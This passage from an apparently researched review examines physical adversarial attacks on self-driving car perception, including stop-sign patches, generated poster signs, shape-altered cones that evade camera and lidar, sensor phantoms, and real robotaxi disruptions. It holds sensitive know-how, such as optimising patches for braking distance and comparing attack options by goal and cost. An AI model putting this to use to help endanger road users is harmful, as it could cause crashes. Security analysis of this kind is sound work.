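Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors against open networks, from 30 m away up to the sign itself. The table compares SysHA with the average share of frames in which the sign was hidden. The transfer columns show averages over six networks that the team had not used to compute the patterns.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
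|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 and the attack by Jia and colleagues would rarely hide a sign from a car that remembers signs it has already detected, even if the attacker knows the car's neural network. Jia's pattern worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 m but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 m, so an approaching car would probably detect the sign at that distance and remember it.

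Two of the attacks scored higher on SysHA when transferred than in the white-box test, although they hid the sign in fewer frames. This is probably because the transferred patterns fooled some of the six networks for almost the whole approach and others hardly at all, and a few complete successes can raise the average. The results on the cars were similarly split, with two complete successes and 28 complete failures.

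The scores also reverse the ranking of the hiding and appearing attacks proposed in *Seeing isn't Believing*. In the white-box test, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack. With memory included, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%, and their transfer scores were 64.2% and 12.4%.

Some refinements to appearing attacks improve frame-level success but add little to SysAA. One design from *Seeing isn't Believing* places a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added it to RP2's appearing attack, the frame-level success rate rose by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already created a false sign at some point during nearly every approach.

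### What the car tests leave open

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the 6.67% figure does not measure how often a false sign would fool these cars. The evidence that appearing attacks are easier comes from their formula and from open networks.

They also did not test misreadings such as McAfee's, in which a 35 sign was read as 85. How memory affects these misreadings depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away, when the camera first recognises the sign. If a later reading replaces the first, a speed-limit attack has to work close to the sign. Outsiders do not know which rule each manufacturer uses.

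All the patterns came from two open networks, and the team did not adjust them to the cars. An attacker who owned the target model could try many versions and keep the ones that worked, as McAfee did when it reduced its stickers to a strip of tape. The survey therefore shows how well published attacks work without adjustment, and a patient attacker could probably do better.

Because the cars are anonymous, other researchers can't repeat the test on C2, and its owners can't find out that theirs is the vulnerable model. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars about the results.

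They also recorded only what the car displayed. A missing symbol matters little to a driver who has seen the sign, and a displayed stop sign does not mean the car would brake.

### A generated image on two commercial cars

A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did test appearing attacks on production cars. In it, Ma and colleagues present DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to create pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs. The attacker describes a sign but replaces its most recognisable feature, for example with a painted ghost instead of the word STOP. The program then adjusts the picture until an open detector identifies it as the sign with high confidence.

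The team printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and placed some straight ahead of the cars and others to the side. On a sunny afternoon, it drove two unnamed cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each scenario. Because one of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs, the team mainly used pictures meant to be read as a 5 km/h limit. It also tried a "Children Crossing" sign on one car. Between runs, the team drove the car away from the site to clear its memory.

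The cars displayed the false signs in 97% of runs overall. Ma and colleagues do not break this down by car, sign or position. They also report no drives past an ordinary poster with similar shapes and colours, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimisation. Even so, displaying a 5 km/h limit in response to a generated picture is a system-level error.

This fits the prediction that memory makes appearing attacks easier than hiding attacks, but does not prove it. The two studies used different cars, signs and methods, and DiffSign also transferred unusually well between open networks. In digital tests on eight detectors, including the one used to compute the pictures, DiffSign averaged 82.7% success. The older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* averaged 17.0%, most of which came from its 98.6% success on its own target network. To isolate the effect of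 memory, researchers would have to run hiding and appearing attacks on the same cars.

It is less certain that drivers would overlook the posters. In a survey of 121 people, 41% thought the DiffSign images were likely to appear in daily life, against 12% to 18% for three earlier methods that mostly hid the target sign from people. In the same survey, 21% saw a real sign in a DiffSign image, but that figure may not apply to the car tests, because the comparison centred on stop signs and the car tests used other types.

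Another of the team's experiments helps explain why the pictures fool detectors more often than people. When the generated stop signs lacked the word STOP, only 19% of people recognised them, but the detector still identified a stop sign in 82% of images. Detection fell to 69% without the usual colour and 62% without the usual shape. People seem to rely mainly on the word, while the detector gives more weight to shape and colour. An ODD attribute could record the presence of roadside posters, but not that a detector will misidentify one as a speed limit sign.

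Existing filters for adversarial patches did not reliably stop the attack. NutNet reduced its success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. NAPGuard kept detection of real signs at 97% but let 83% of the attacks through. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely more on text. An attacker would then have to include more of the sign's wording, which would make the picture easier for people to recognise as a false sign.

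## Tests of whether a false detection causes a dangerous manoeuvre

The tests on commercial cars recorded what appeared on the dashboard. The stages that act on a detection determine whether the same errors would make a car run a stop sign or hit something, and some of these stages can correct a mistake.

### Between the detection and the crash

Tracking smooths out brief detection errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo and colleagues describe trackers that start tracking an object after H detections in a row and drop it after R misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, so at 20 frames a second it keeps tracking a sign through five missed frames, or a quarter of a second. Production cars that store a sign's position retain it much longer.

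A car can use a map to stop at a known stop sign even if its camera misses the sign, but maps don't include pedestrians or newly placed cones. Lidar and radar can detect those, although they can't read signs.

The planner decides whether an object matters mainly by checking whether it is in the car's path. A small error at the edge of the lane can therefore do more harm than a large one elsewhere. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) demonstrates this in a driving simulator with position errors of at most half a metre. The car braked on a clear road when the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's own lane, and it hit a stopped vehicle that the attack made appear to be outside the lane. The attacker falsified data that vehicles share with each other rather than a sensor signal, but a planner would probably respond in the same way to a position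 falsified through a sensor.

Automatic emergency braking is the last safeguard, but it is imperfect. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 report that the systems in popular cars failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

How long an attack has to last depends on the braking distance,

d = v² / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop. If it can first detect a sign at 40 m, an attacker has to hide the sign for the next 26 m. The car covers that in 1.9 seconds, or about 38 frames at 20 frames a second. After that, a detection comes too late for the car to stop at the line, though it can still slow down.

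An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames, with independent errors, would hide it in all 38 frames only about 2% of the time, so it would usually fail if one detection is enough to make the car brake. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, the same attack would succeed more than 99% of the time. Requiring several detections in a row protects the car from brief false detections, but it also helps an attacker hide something.

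Higher speed also helps the attacker. At 70 km/h the braking distance is 27 m, so the sign has to stay hidden for only 13 m, or about 14 frames.

### Stop signs in a simulated drive

Wang, who also led the survey of commercial cars, and her co-authors chose five published combinations of attack and detector. They used RP2 against YOLOv2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and Jia and colleagues' attack against YOLOv3 and YOLOv5.

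The researchers printed the altered signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m to 4 m away. They divided this distance into nine stretches and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each. In a driving simulator, they then discarded correct detections at random at the measured rates. If an attack had worked in 60% of frames in one stretch, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there. The simulator therefore did not have to draw the printed pattern realistically. A tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed controller drove the car, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

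None of the five attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although their average success rate over the nine stretches was about 45%. The car always started tracking the sign before reaching its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the braking distance was about 15 m, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

The highest success rate, 71.2% for RP2, is especially misleading because YOLOv2 could not find the clean sign from more than 20 m away. Averaged over the same nine stretches, it missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time. The attack therefore added fewer than five percentage points.

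Zero violations in ten runs at each speed is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26% at that speed. The simulation may also make the car look safer than it is, because it discards each detection independently. Real errors tend to cluster, and a cluster of misses makes a tracker drop a sign.

### Designing the attack around the car's motion

The researchers then changed how the attacker computes the pattern. RP2 and similar methods average their loss over many views of the sign, and earlier work sampled the sign's size in those views evenly. A moving car doesn't see the sizes evenly. A sign of width L at distance D has a width in pixels of

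s = L · f / D

where f is the focal length. The size changes slowly while the car is far away and quickly at the end, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A sign 30 pixels wide should therefore appear in the optimisation four times as often as one 60 pixels wide.

The second change was to ignore distances that can't affect the outcome. Within the braking distance it is too late to stop, and beyond the detector's range the object wouldn't be detected anyway. When a pattern is computed for every apparent size, much of the optimisation goes to the last few metres. In one simulated test, an RP2 pattern computed this way worked 98.6% of the time at 4 to 5 m but never at 10 to 15 m. A pattern computed only for smaller sizes worked 68.3% of the time at 10 to 15 m.

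The table shows how often the car ran the stop sign in ten trials at each speed. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for the clean sign.

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
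| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. On its own, sampling the sizes correctly raised it by only 20 points, and restricting the distances raised it by 28. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required smoothing the pattern. Slow cars are harder to fool because they can brake later, so the attack has to keep working close to the sign, where these patterns are weakest.

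The 80% result also depends heavily on how the car stores detections. Between 15 and 20 m, the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in only 47.2% of frames. A car at 30 mph crosses those 5 m in about seven frames. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, it would get them in about 19% of approaches, which is consistent with the car stopping in two of ten runs. A car that stored the sign after a single detection would miss it in all seven frames only about 0.5% of the time. The redesigned attack might therefore fail on many of the production cars that memorise signs.

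Wang, Luo and colleagues also varied the tracker and the braking strength for the attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. The redesigned pattern caused violations in about 98% of runs on average, and the original in 18%. The original caused violations only under gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², at which a car needs about 36 m to stop. At 35 to 40 m, YOLOv5 detected even the clean sign in just a quarter of frames. The paper gives no violation rate for the clean sign in these settings, so some of the original pattern's violations might have happened without an attack.

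The claim that earlier attacks had no effect on driving applies only to stop signs. The team also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a published pattern meant to hide the wearer. The original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. Without a collision rate for an ordinary shirt, it is hard to tell how many of the collisions the patterns caused.

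All the redesigned attacks are white-box, and nobody in the study drove a real automated car past the signs. The results are still good evidence that a hiding attack has to work while the car has time to stop.

### Fusion as a safeguard

A car with several sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera with probability c and the lidar with probability l, independently of each other. If the car reacts to an object that either sensor reports, a hiding attack has to fool both and succeeds with probability

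c × l

but an appearing attack needs to fool only one and succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − c)(1 − l)

If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, the two formulas swap. When c and l are both 50%, one kind of attack has a 25% chance of succeeding and the other has a 75% chance under either rule.

Some networks learn how to combine sensor data instead of following a fixed rule, but an attack on one sensor can still fool them. In the ATLAS tests, phantom cars that existed only in the lidar data fooled such networks.

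Sensor fusion protects a car best if an attacker can't fool every sensor at once. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar, and earlier laser attacks on lidar had not been shown to fool camera detectors. Cao and colleagues looked for a single change that would affect both sensors, and chose the object's shape. A dent moves the lidar points and changes the shading and outline in the camera image.

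### An object that neither sensor detects

The team started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and shifted points on its surface by up to 2 cm in each direction. A program calculated how each shift would change the camera image and the lidar points, and searched for a shape that both detectors would miss. Lidar networks often group points into cells, and because a point is either inside a cell or outside it, the optimiser had no gradual change to follow. The team therefore replaced the sharp boundary with a smooth approximation.

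The researchers tested a cone, a bench and a child's toy car against four combinations of camera and lidar detectors, mainly from Apollo and the open-source system Autoware. For each pairing, they inserted a version of the object with a computed shape into 100 recorded street scenes in which the detectors always found the normal version. They counted a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the two outputs could have recovered it. The attack succeeded every time with the cone and bench, and at least 91% of the time with the toy car. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the effect came from the computed shape and not simply from damage.

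An operational design domain (ODD) attribute might record that a road has cones on it, but not that the cones have 2 cm dents. In a survey of 105 people, respondents found the altered cone as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary broken cones.

The physical tests are more limited. The team printed a full-size cube, 75 cm across, and drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around it. Apollo's older lidar detector found a normal cube in 84 of 99 scans and the altered one in 1 of 108. The researchers had lost access to the vehicle when they wanted to add a camera, so they built a miniature road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. The normal cone was detected at 19 of 20 positions, and both detectors missed the altered one at 18. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors, far too close for a car at normal speed to stop.

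In the closed-loop test, Apollo drove a simulated car towards a cone at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped before the normal one in all 100. Neither detector found the altered cone in any frame, so the tracker never had an object to track. Hitting an ordinary plastic cone would do little damage, so the danger depends on the attacker making the cone heavy or hiding something behind it.

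The attacker also needs to know both networks, although shapes computed for one combination of detectors worked on the others about 75% of the time. The team did not test learned fusion or any system with radar. It expects radar to make the attack harder but not impossible, because an object's shape affects radar echoes too.

Smoothing the sensor data lowered the success rate to 66%, and the detectors could still detect normal cones. Retraining YOLOv3 on altered objects lowered the success rate for the bench to 69%. An attacker who took these defences into account might succeed more often.

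### A phantom in camera and lidar data

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes an attack that would make a false pedestrian or car appear to both the camera and the lidar. Infrared light would put the false object into the camera image while a lidar spoofer added points at the same place, so checking one sensor against the other would confirm the false detection.

The experiment simulated the result of the attack but not its hardware. A program pasted pictures of real pedestrians and cars into 400 recorded scenes and added matching lidar points 20 to 40 m ahead. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%), with success rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians. A detection counted as a success if it had the right label, a confidence above 0.5 and a box that overlapped the intended position.

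These figures apply only if the attacker has already synchronised and aligned the false camera and lidar signals. The two signals would have to reach the car within tens of milliseconds of each other. A car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 m in 50 milliseconds, so even a short delay would put the projected image and the false lidar points in different places. The attacker would also need to estimate the relative positions of the camera and lidar and keep adjusting the projection as the car approached.

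The study doesn't show that coordinating the false points with the false picture caused the success either. The detector was based on PointPillars, a network designed for lidar points, and the study did not test the false points or the false picture separately, so the points alone may have been enough. The scenes were single recordings, so the test did not include tracking, planning or braking. The study shows that a detector will accept well-made false data, which earlier lidar injection studies had also found, but it adds little evidence about whether a real car would brake.

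### How little of the research tests fusion or real roads

The 2026 survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on driving perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven examine attacks on sensor fusion, and some of those manipulate just one sensor. In 41 studies, the attacker alters what a sensor receives. Sixteen propose fusion as a defence or design a defence for it, often without testing whether the defence would stop the attack they study.

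The survey counts 15 studies with real-world testing, and fewer that cover varied weather and light. Its table lists physical test conditions for more than 15 studies, so its criterion for real-world testing is unclear. Even a broader count would include many tests of a sensor or network in which no car was driving itself.

They attribute the gap partly to the expense and difficulty of the experiments. An attack on sensor fusion needs equipment for several sensors, precise timing, and expertise in signal processing, machine learning and vehicle engineering. Road tests need a closed track, safety drivers and an instrumented car.

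### From simulators to robotaxis

Companies built driving simulators to develop ordinary driving functions, so most lack the physics needed to test whether an attack works. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, simulating an infrared attack realistically would require modelling the camera's filter, the way bright light overloads its pixels, and the loss of light in humid or dusty air. For lidar spoofing, the simulator would need to model the timing of each pulse, the spread of the beam and the sensor's internal processing. Leaving out such details usually makes an attack look easier than it is. The dirty road patch simulation, for instance, left out emergency braking.

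A simulator can also make attacks look less dangerous if it tests only one approach to one sign and misses later problems. *AD²* (2026) instead scores whole trips by traffic violations and the share of the route completed. It tests driving agents that use several sensors and disturbs their cameras either continuously or at intervals.

Even an accurate simulator can only test the software that researchers have. The stop-sign study combined Apollo's planner with OpenPilot's speed controller and a general-purpose tracker, a combination that no company sells. The physical lidar test with Autoware used a small development vehicle at low speed. A robotaxi may have many more sensors with overlapping views, a detailed map and detectors trained on the operator's own recordings. In discussing defences, Cao and colleagues suggest that a sensor on another corner of the roof might detect an object shaped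 to escape one camera and one lidar.

This is a reason to doubt the published attack success rates for robotaxis, but it doesn't show that robotaxis are safe from these attacks. Operators don't publish their fusion rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a car will still brake for an obstacle that one of its sensors has lost. Operators could find out more cheaply than academics because they already have the cars, the test tracks and simulators that run their real software.

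## Reports from public roads and the choices open to an attacker

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial patch, a projector or a lidar spoofer against a car in traffic, and the people known to have used these methods were testing them.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, in driving or any other field. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, recommended Gupta and Passerone's survey as a summary of attacks on car vision up to September 2026. The examples he picked out, such as turning a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign with a flashlight, are research demonstrations.

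### Why reports could miss an attack

An attack can enter a crash database only if somebody recognises it. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received reports of 617 crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024. Crash forms usually have fields for the weather, the light, the road surface and what the car hit, but they may have none for a suspected attack. An attack would then appear only if the person filling in the form thought of it and described it in their own words. If a car brakes for a phantom but hits nothing, there may be no crash report.

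The physical evidence is also easy to lose. Phantoms and laser pulses leave nothing at the roadside, and the car may not store its sensor data from the attack. A patch stays in place, but if it looks like graffiti or a road repair, an investigator would have little reason to run the car's software on pictures of it.

An attack can also look like an ordinary fault. In July 2023, San Francisco's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents involving driverless taxis since May 2022 (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The cars had run over fire hoses and blocked fire engines. If someone had stopped one of them with a phantom, it would probably have been recorded as another failure of the same kind.

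Suppose that each attack has a probability q of being recognised and made public. The chance that n attacks produce no confirmed case is then

(1 − q)^n

if the attacks are independent. With q at 5%, twenty attacks would all go unnoticed 36% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 0.6% of the time. Nobody knows the real value of q, and it is probably lower for a phantom than for a sticker. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence that attacks are not common, but weak evidence that there have been none.

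### Cones, T-shirts and people in the road

People have deliberately interfered with driverless cars in much simpler ways. In July 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. The group was protesting against Waymo and Cruise, the two companies then running driverless taxis in San Francisco. A state commission was due to vote shortly afterwards on letting them expand.

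The evidence for these incidents is strong. A Mission Local reporter followed four members on 8 July as they looked for cars to disable. Their third and last target that night was a Cruise vehicle. An NPR report, which KQED republished as *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, describes two masked people putting a cone on a car, which stayed still and flashed its orange side lights. The report attributes dozens of such incidents to the group over a few months. A car with a cone on it normally doesn't move until someone removes the cone.

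Neither company told NPR why a cone has this effect. Waymo told The Drive, in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, that the group misunderstood how the cars work. It called the practice vandalism and said it would inform the police. Cruise told Fortune that the cones had little impact on its fleet. Neither company disputed that the practice was happening.

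The cone is a real object, so a car that stops for it may be perceiving it correctly. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that driving software is often overly cautious because safety violations are so serious, and that ordinary objects can therefore make it stop or swerve. He had studied open-source software, not the cars in San Francisco. If those cars behave the same way, an attacker who only wants to stop one doesn't need to deceive its sensors.

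A 2024 test in Arizona came closer to the sign attacks described earlier. Jason Carr, a content creator, stood near the edge of a road wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, and Waymo cars stopped for him (OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024)). Some viewers objected that the cars were only reacting to a pedestrian. CarExpert reports that Carr repeated the test from the footpath, and that a stopped car drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Because he was still there when he hid the shirt, the picture probably caused the stop. At night, according to Carscoops, the cars stopped in only some runs, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

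All of this rests on Carr's own videos, and nobody seems to have repeated the test under controlled conditions. Carr suspected that the car mistook him for a road worker holding a stop sign. If so, stopping was sensible, because a car that ignored hand-held signs would be dangerous at roadworks. A manufacturer therefore could not safely remove the weakness by programming the car to ignore every stop sign that isn't on a post.

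A person can stop a driverless car just by standing in front of it. In 2024, two men did this to a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. She filmed them and told KQED that the exchange lasted a few minutes. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Waymo Driverless Taxi Allegedly Stalled During Pedestrian Harassment Incident in San Francisco* (2024). Earlier that year, a crowd in the same city destroyed a Waymo, and Fortune (2024) could not tell whether the crowd was hostile to robotaxis or had got carried away while celebrating.

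### Errors without an attacker

Cars on public roads also make errors like the ones these attacks cause, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In July 2021, a Tesla owner posted a video in which the car's display repeatedly showed the low, yellow moon as an amber traffic light, and he said the car kept trying to slow down. Another owner filmed a Tesla slowing for a stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard. The evidence in both cases is the driver's own recording, which shows what the car did but not which part of the software was responsible.

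The billboard video makes the phantom experiment with a hacked advertisement more believable, because a printed advertisement had a similar effect without any hacking. An ODD attribute might record a clear night or the presence of advertising, but it would not record that the moon appeared at the height of a traffic light or that an advertisement included a stop sign.

An attacker can copy one of these errors after somebody else has found and filmed it, without computing anything. The errors also help the manufacturer, because an accidental error comes with a recording and no adversary is changing tactics after each fix.

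### Why not just remove the sign?

If cones and T-shirts work, it isn't obvious why anyone would bother computing a patch. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), soon after the first stop-sign experiments. They mainly criticised a large body of work on defences, most of which assumes that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly, by less than some limit ε. They asked which real attacker would have to obey that rule, and could not find a convincing example of a product or service where the change had to be imperceptible.

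They then considered the stop sign, the example that such papers cited most often. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any distance or angle. A computed sticker takes effort and expertise, and may not transfer to the car's network.

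Gilmer and colleagues add that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs down and some junctions should have a sign but don't. It also has to cope with pedestrians wearing shirts that show road signs. Gilmer's team did a quick web search six years before Carr's test and found many sellers of these shirts. In their view, a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well would not obviously be an improvement.

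The argument is convincing against defences that consider only tiny changes, but weaker against the physical attacks in the earlier sections, most of which are not limited to such changes. Gilmer and colleagues describe the 2017 stickers as far from subtle. A fallen sign is also certain to fool only the sign detector. A car with a map may still stop at the junction, and Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a car that misses the sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. Both safeguards work equally well against a patch that hides the sign, so they give the attacker no reason to prefer a patch to a fallen sign.

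### What attackers do in other fields

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues approached the same question by looking at what attackers actually do. Gradients here are the pixel-by-pixel calculations that methods such as RP2 use.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and human experts had to decide. Apruzzese and colleagues went through these pages by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked more closely at a few of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

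This sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would exclude a computed attack that made the detector confidently accept a fake page. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious about the claim in their title. When they ask whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)". Phishing also differs from attacks on driving systems because a phisher wants money, can try thousands of pages at almost no cost, and works from a distance.

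Their economic argument applies to roads better than the phishing data does. An attacker chooses the method that achieves the goal with the least money and time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Many papers count queries, the attempts an attacker makes on the target system. In a 2021 phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their own expertise.

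Companies seem to hold a similar view. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users, concludes that the most commonly studied adversarial examples are not a significant concern in deployment. In the industry interviews of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), respondents were interested in attacks on physical objects but did not rank them high among their worries. Both studies are six years old, and neither focuses on cars.

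Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a defence is worth its cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary network, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary network and that none fools the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust network pays off when

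z < p · A

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, it may lose up to 0.95 percentage points. If an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same comparison gives

z < r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

In the SLAP study described earlier, retraining networks against projected patterns reduced their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If one sign in a million is under attack, a loss of half a point would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did more than 5,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The ratio could be that high, because most misread signs do no harm, whereas an attacker chooses a place where the misreading matters. But such a high threshold favours defences that don't reduce accuracy, such as comparing the camera's reading with a map.

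### Reasons to choose a patch, a projector or a laser

A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, and drivers may well notice and report it, whereas a patch that affects only machines leaves them a sign they can still read. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer and be easier to deny. Even a road crew, for example, might mistake the dirty road patch for an ordinary repair.

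An attacker who wants to harm one particular person has a further reason not to remove a sign, because the next car to arrive may not be the target's. The attacker can instead switch on a projector, infrared laser or lidar spoofer as the target's car approaches and switch it off once the car has passed. But the attacker then has to be nearby, or leave equipment there, during the attack, whereas someone who puts up a sticker can be far away by the time it works.

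The other advantage is scale, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, and a pattern that works on one could work on thousands. This matters less in mixed traffic, since 28 of the 30 combinations tested on commercial cars had no effect. Raff and colleagues say that companies whose models many customers build into their own products are among those that should take adversarial attacks especially seriously. A supplier of camera systems to several car brands is in that position. However, a manufacturer that finds out about the weakness can fix it in all the cars with one update.

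None of these reasons requires the attacker to use gradients. An attacker can switch on an ordinary picture of a stop sign for one car, and the same picture should work on every car that shares the weakness.

### Five options compared

The table compares an attacker's options for changing how a car behaves at a particular place. Nassi and colleagues estimated the cost of the projector, and Sato and colleagues estimated the cost of the lidar spoofer. The other costs are rough judgements.

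| Option | Knowledge needed | Access | Cost | Trace left | Effect on human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or cover a sign | None | A short visit to the sign | Almost nothing | A missing or covered sign | They miss it too |
| Show a fake sign | None | The roadside | Low | The sign, or witnesses who saw a person holding it | They may obey it |
| Computed patch | Machine learning, and the target network or a similar one | One visit to the sign or road | Cheap to print, but many hours of expert work | The patch | Usually small |
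| Projector | None for a plain picture; as for a patch if computed | A suitable surface, and presence as the car passes | A few hundred dollars | No object; perhaps the car's recording | They may see the picture |
| Lidar spoofer | Optics, electronics and the type of sensor | A clear line to the sensor as the car passes | More than $10,000 | No object; perhaps disturbed lidar data | None |

An attacker's best choice depends on the goal. The obvious way to hide a sign from everyone is to remove it, and the obvious way to slow traffic is to put up a fake one. A patch best suits an attacker who wants driving systems to keep failing at one place for weeks without people noticing. A laser suits a skilled attacker who wants to hide an obstacle from one car.

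Projectors are cheap, but attacks that use them have some practical limits. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a projector attack meant to delay a car's perception. It lists surrounding brightness and the need for a suitable surface as constraints, and leaves projecting onto the road itself for later work.

Deceiving a lidar may also cost less than the table suggests. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes using flat mirrors instead of a laser. A mirror redirects the lidar's pulse. If the pulse hits something and returns by the same route, the lidar places a point straight ahead, behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. If the pulse never returns, the lidar detects nothing there, and the mirror can hide whatever is behind it. The attacker needs no electronics or timing, but has to leave a visible object beside the road and has less control over what the lidar reports.

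### Supervised cars

Attacks on driver-assistance systems are possible but don't look like a serious everyday threat. An attacker on a public road can't predict which car model will come past or whether the driver will have the system on. Even if the attack works, the driver may correct the error. An attacker who wants to harm a known person could rent the same car model to practise on, but would still have simpler and more reliable methods.

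False signs and phantoms are the most realistic of these attacks. They require little skill, commercial cars have reacted to them as real in tests, and a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. Lane attacks could do more damage, since the car may leave its lane before the driver reacts, but the attacker has to work on the roadway itself. Tesla's dismissal of the Keen Lab stickers is reasonable as a judgment of how likely such an attack is, but the weakness is still worth fixing because the same kind of error can happen to any owner by accident.

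### Driverless fleets

Attacks meant to stop driverless taxis are realistic today. These cars give an attacker more to gain, because a stationary one blocks traffic and may trap its passenger, even without a crash. Some people have a known motive for stopping them and have already acted on it. The cars also run much the same software and work in a limited area, so anyone can stand on the pavement and try something on one car after another, as Carr did.

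Cones suited the protesters better than an invisible attack would have. One organiser told NPR that the group wanted a funny image that could captivate people, and a car stopping for no visible reason wouldn't be one. A robber would gain little from a phantom, since standing in front of the car also stops it. A phantom would appeal mainly to someone who wants to stop many cars from a distance without anyone knowing why, for instance to discredit an operator.

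Attacks meant to make a driverless car crash are much less realistic. Without access to the software, the attacker would have to defeat several sensors and perhaps a map, and keep the deception going until it is too late to brake. The car also records its surroundings, and an operator would investigate a crash far more thoroughly than a brief stop. But nobody in the car can correct the error, so even a small chance of success deserves attention, particularly when the attacker has the money and skill of a government.

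This assessment could change as operators deal with the simpler methods. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its conventional security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left. Robotaxis still seem fairly far from that point, because even a car that can handle cones must stop for a person who refuses to move.

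## What the attacks change and operating-domain descriptions leave out

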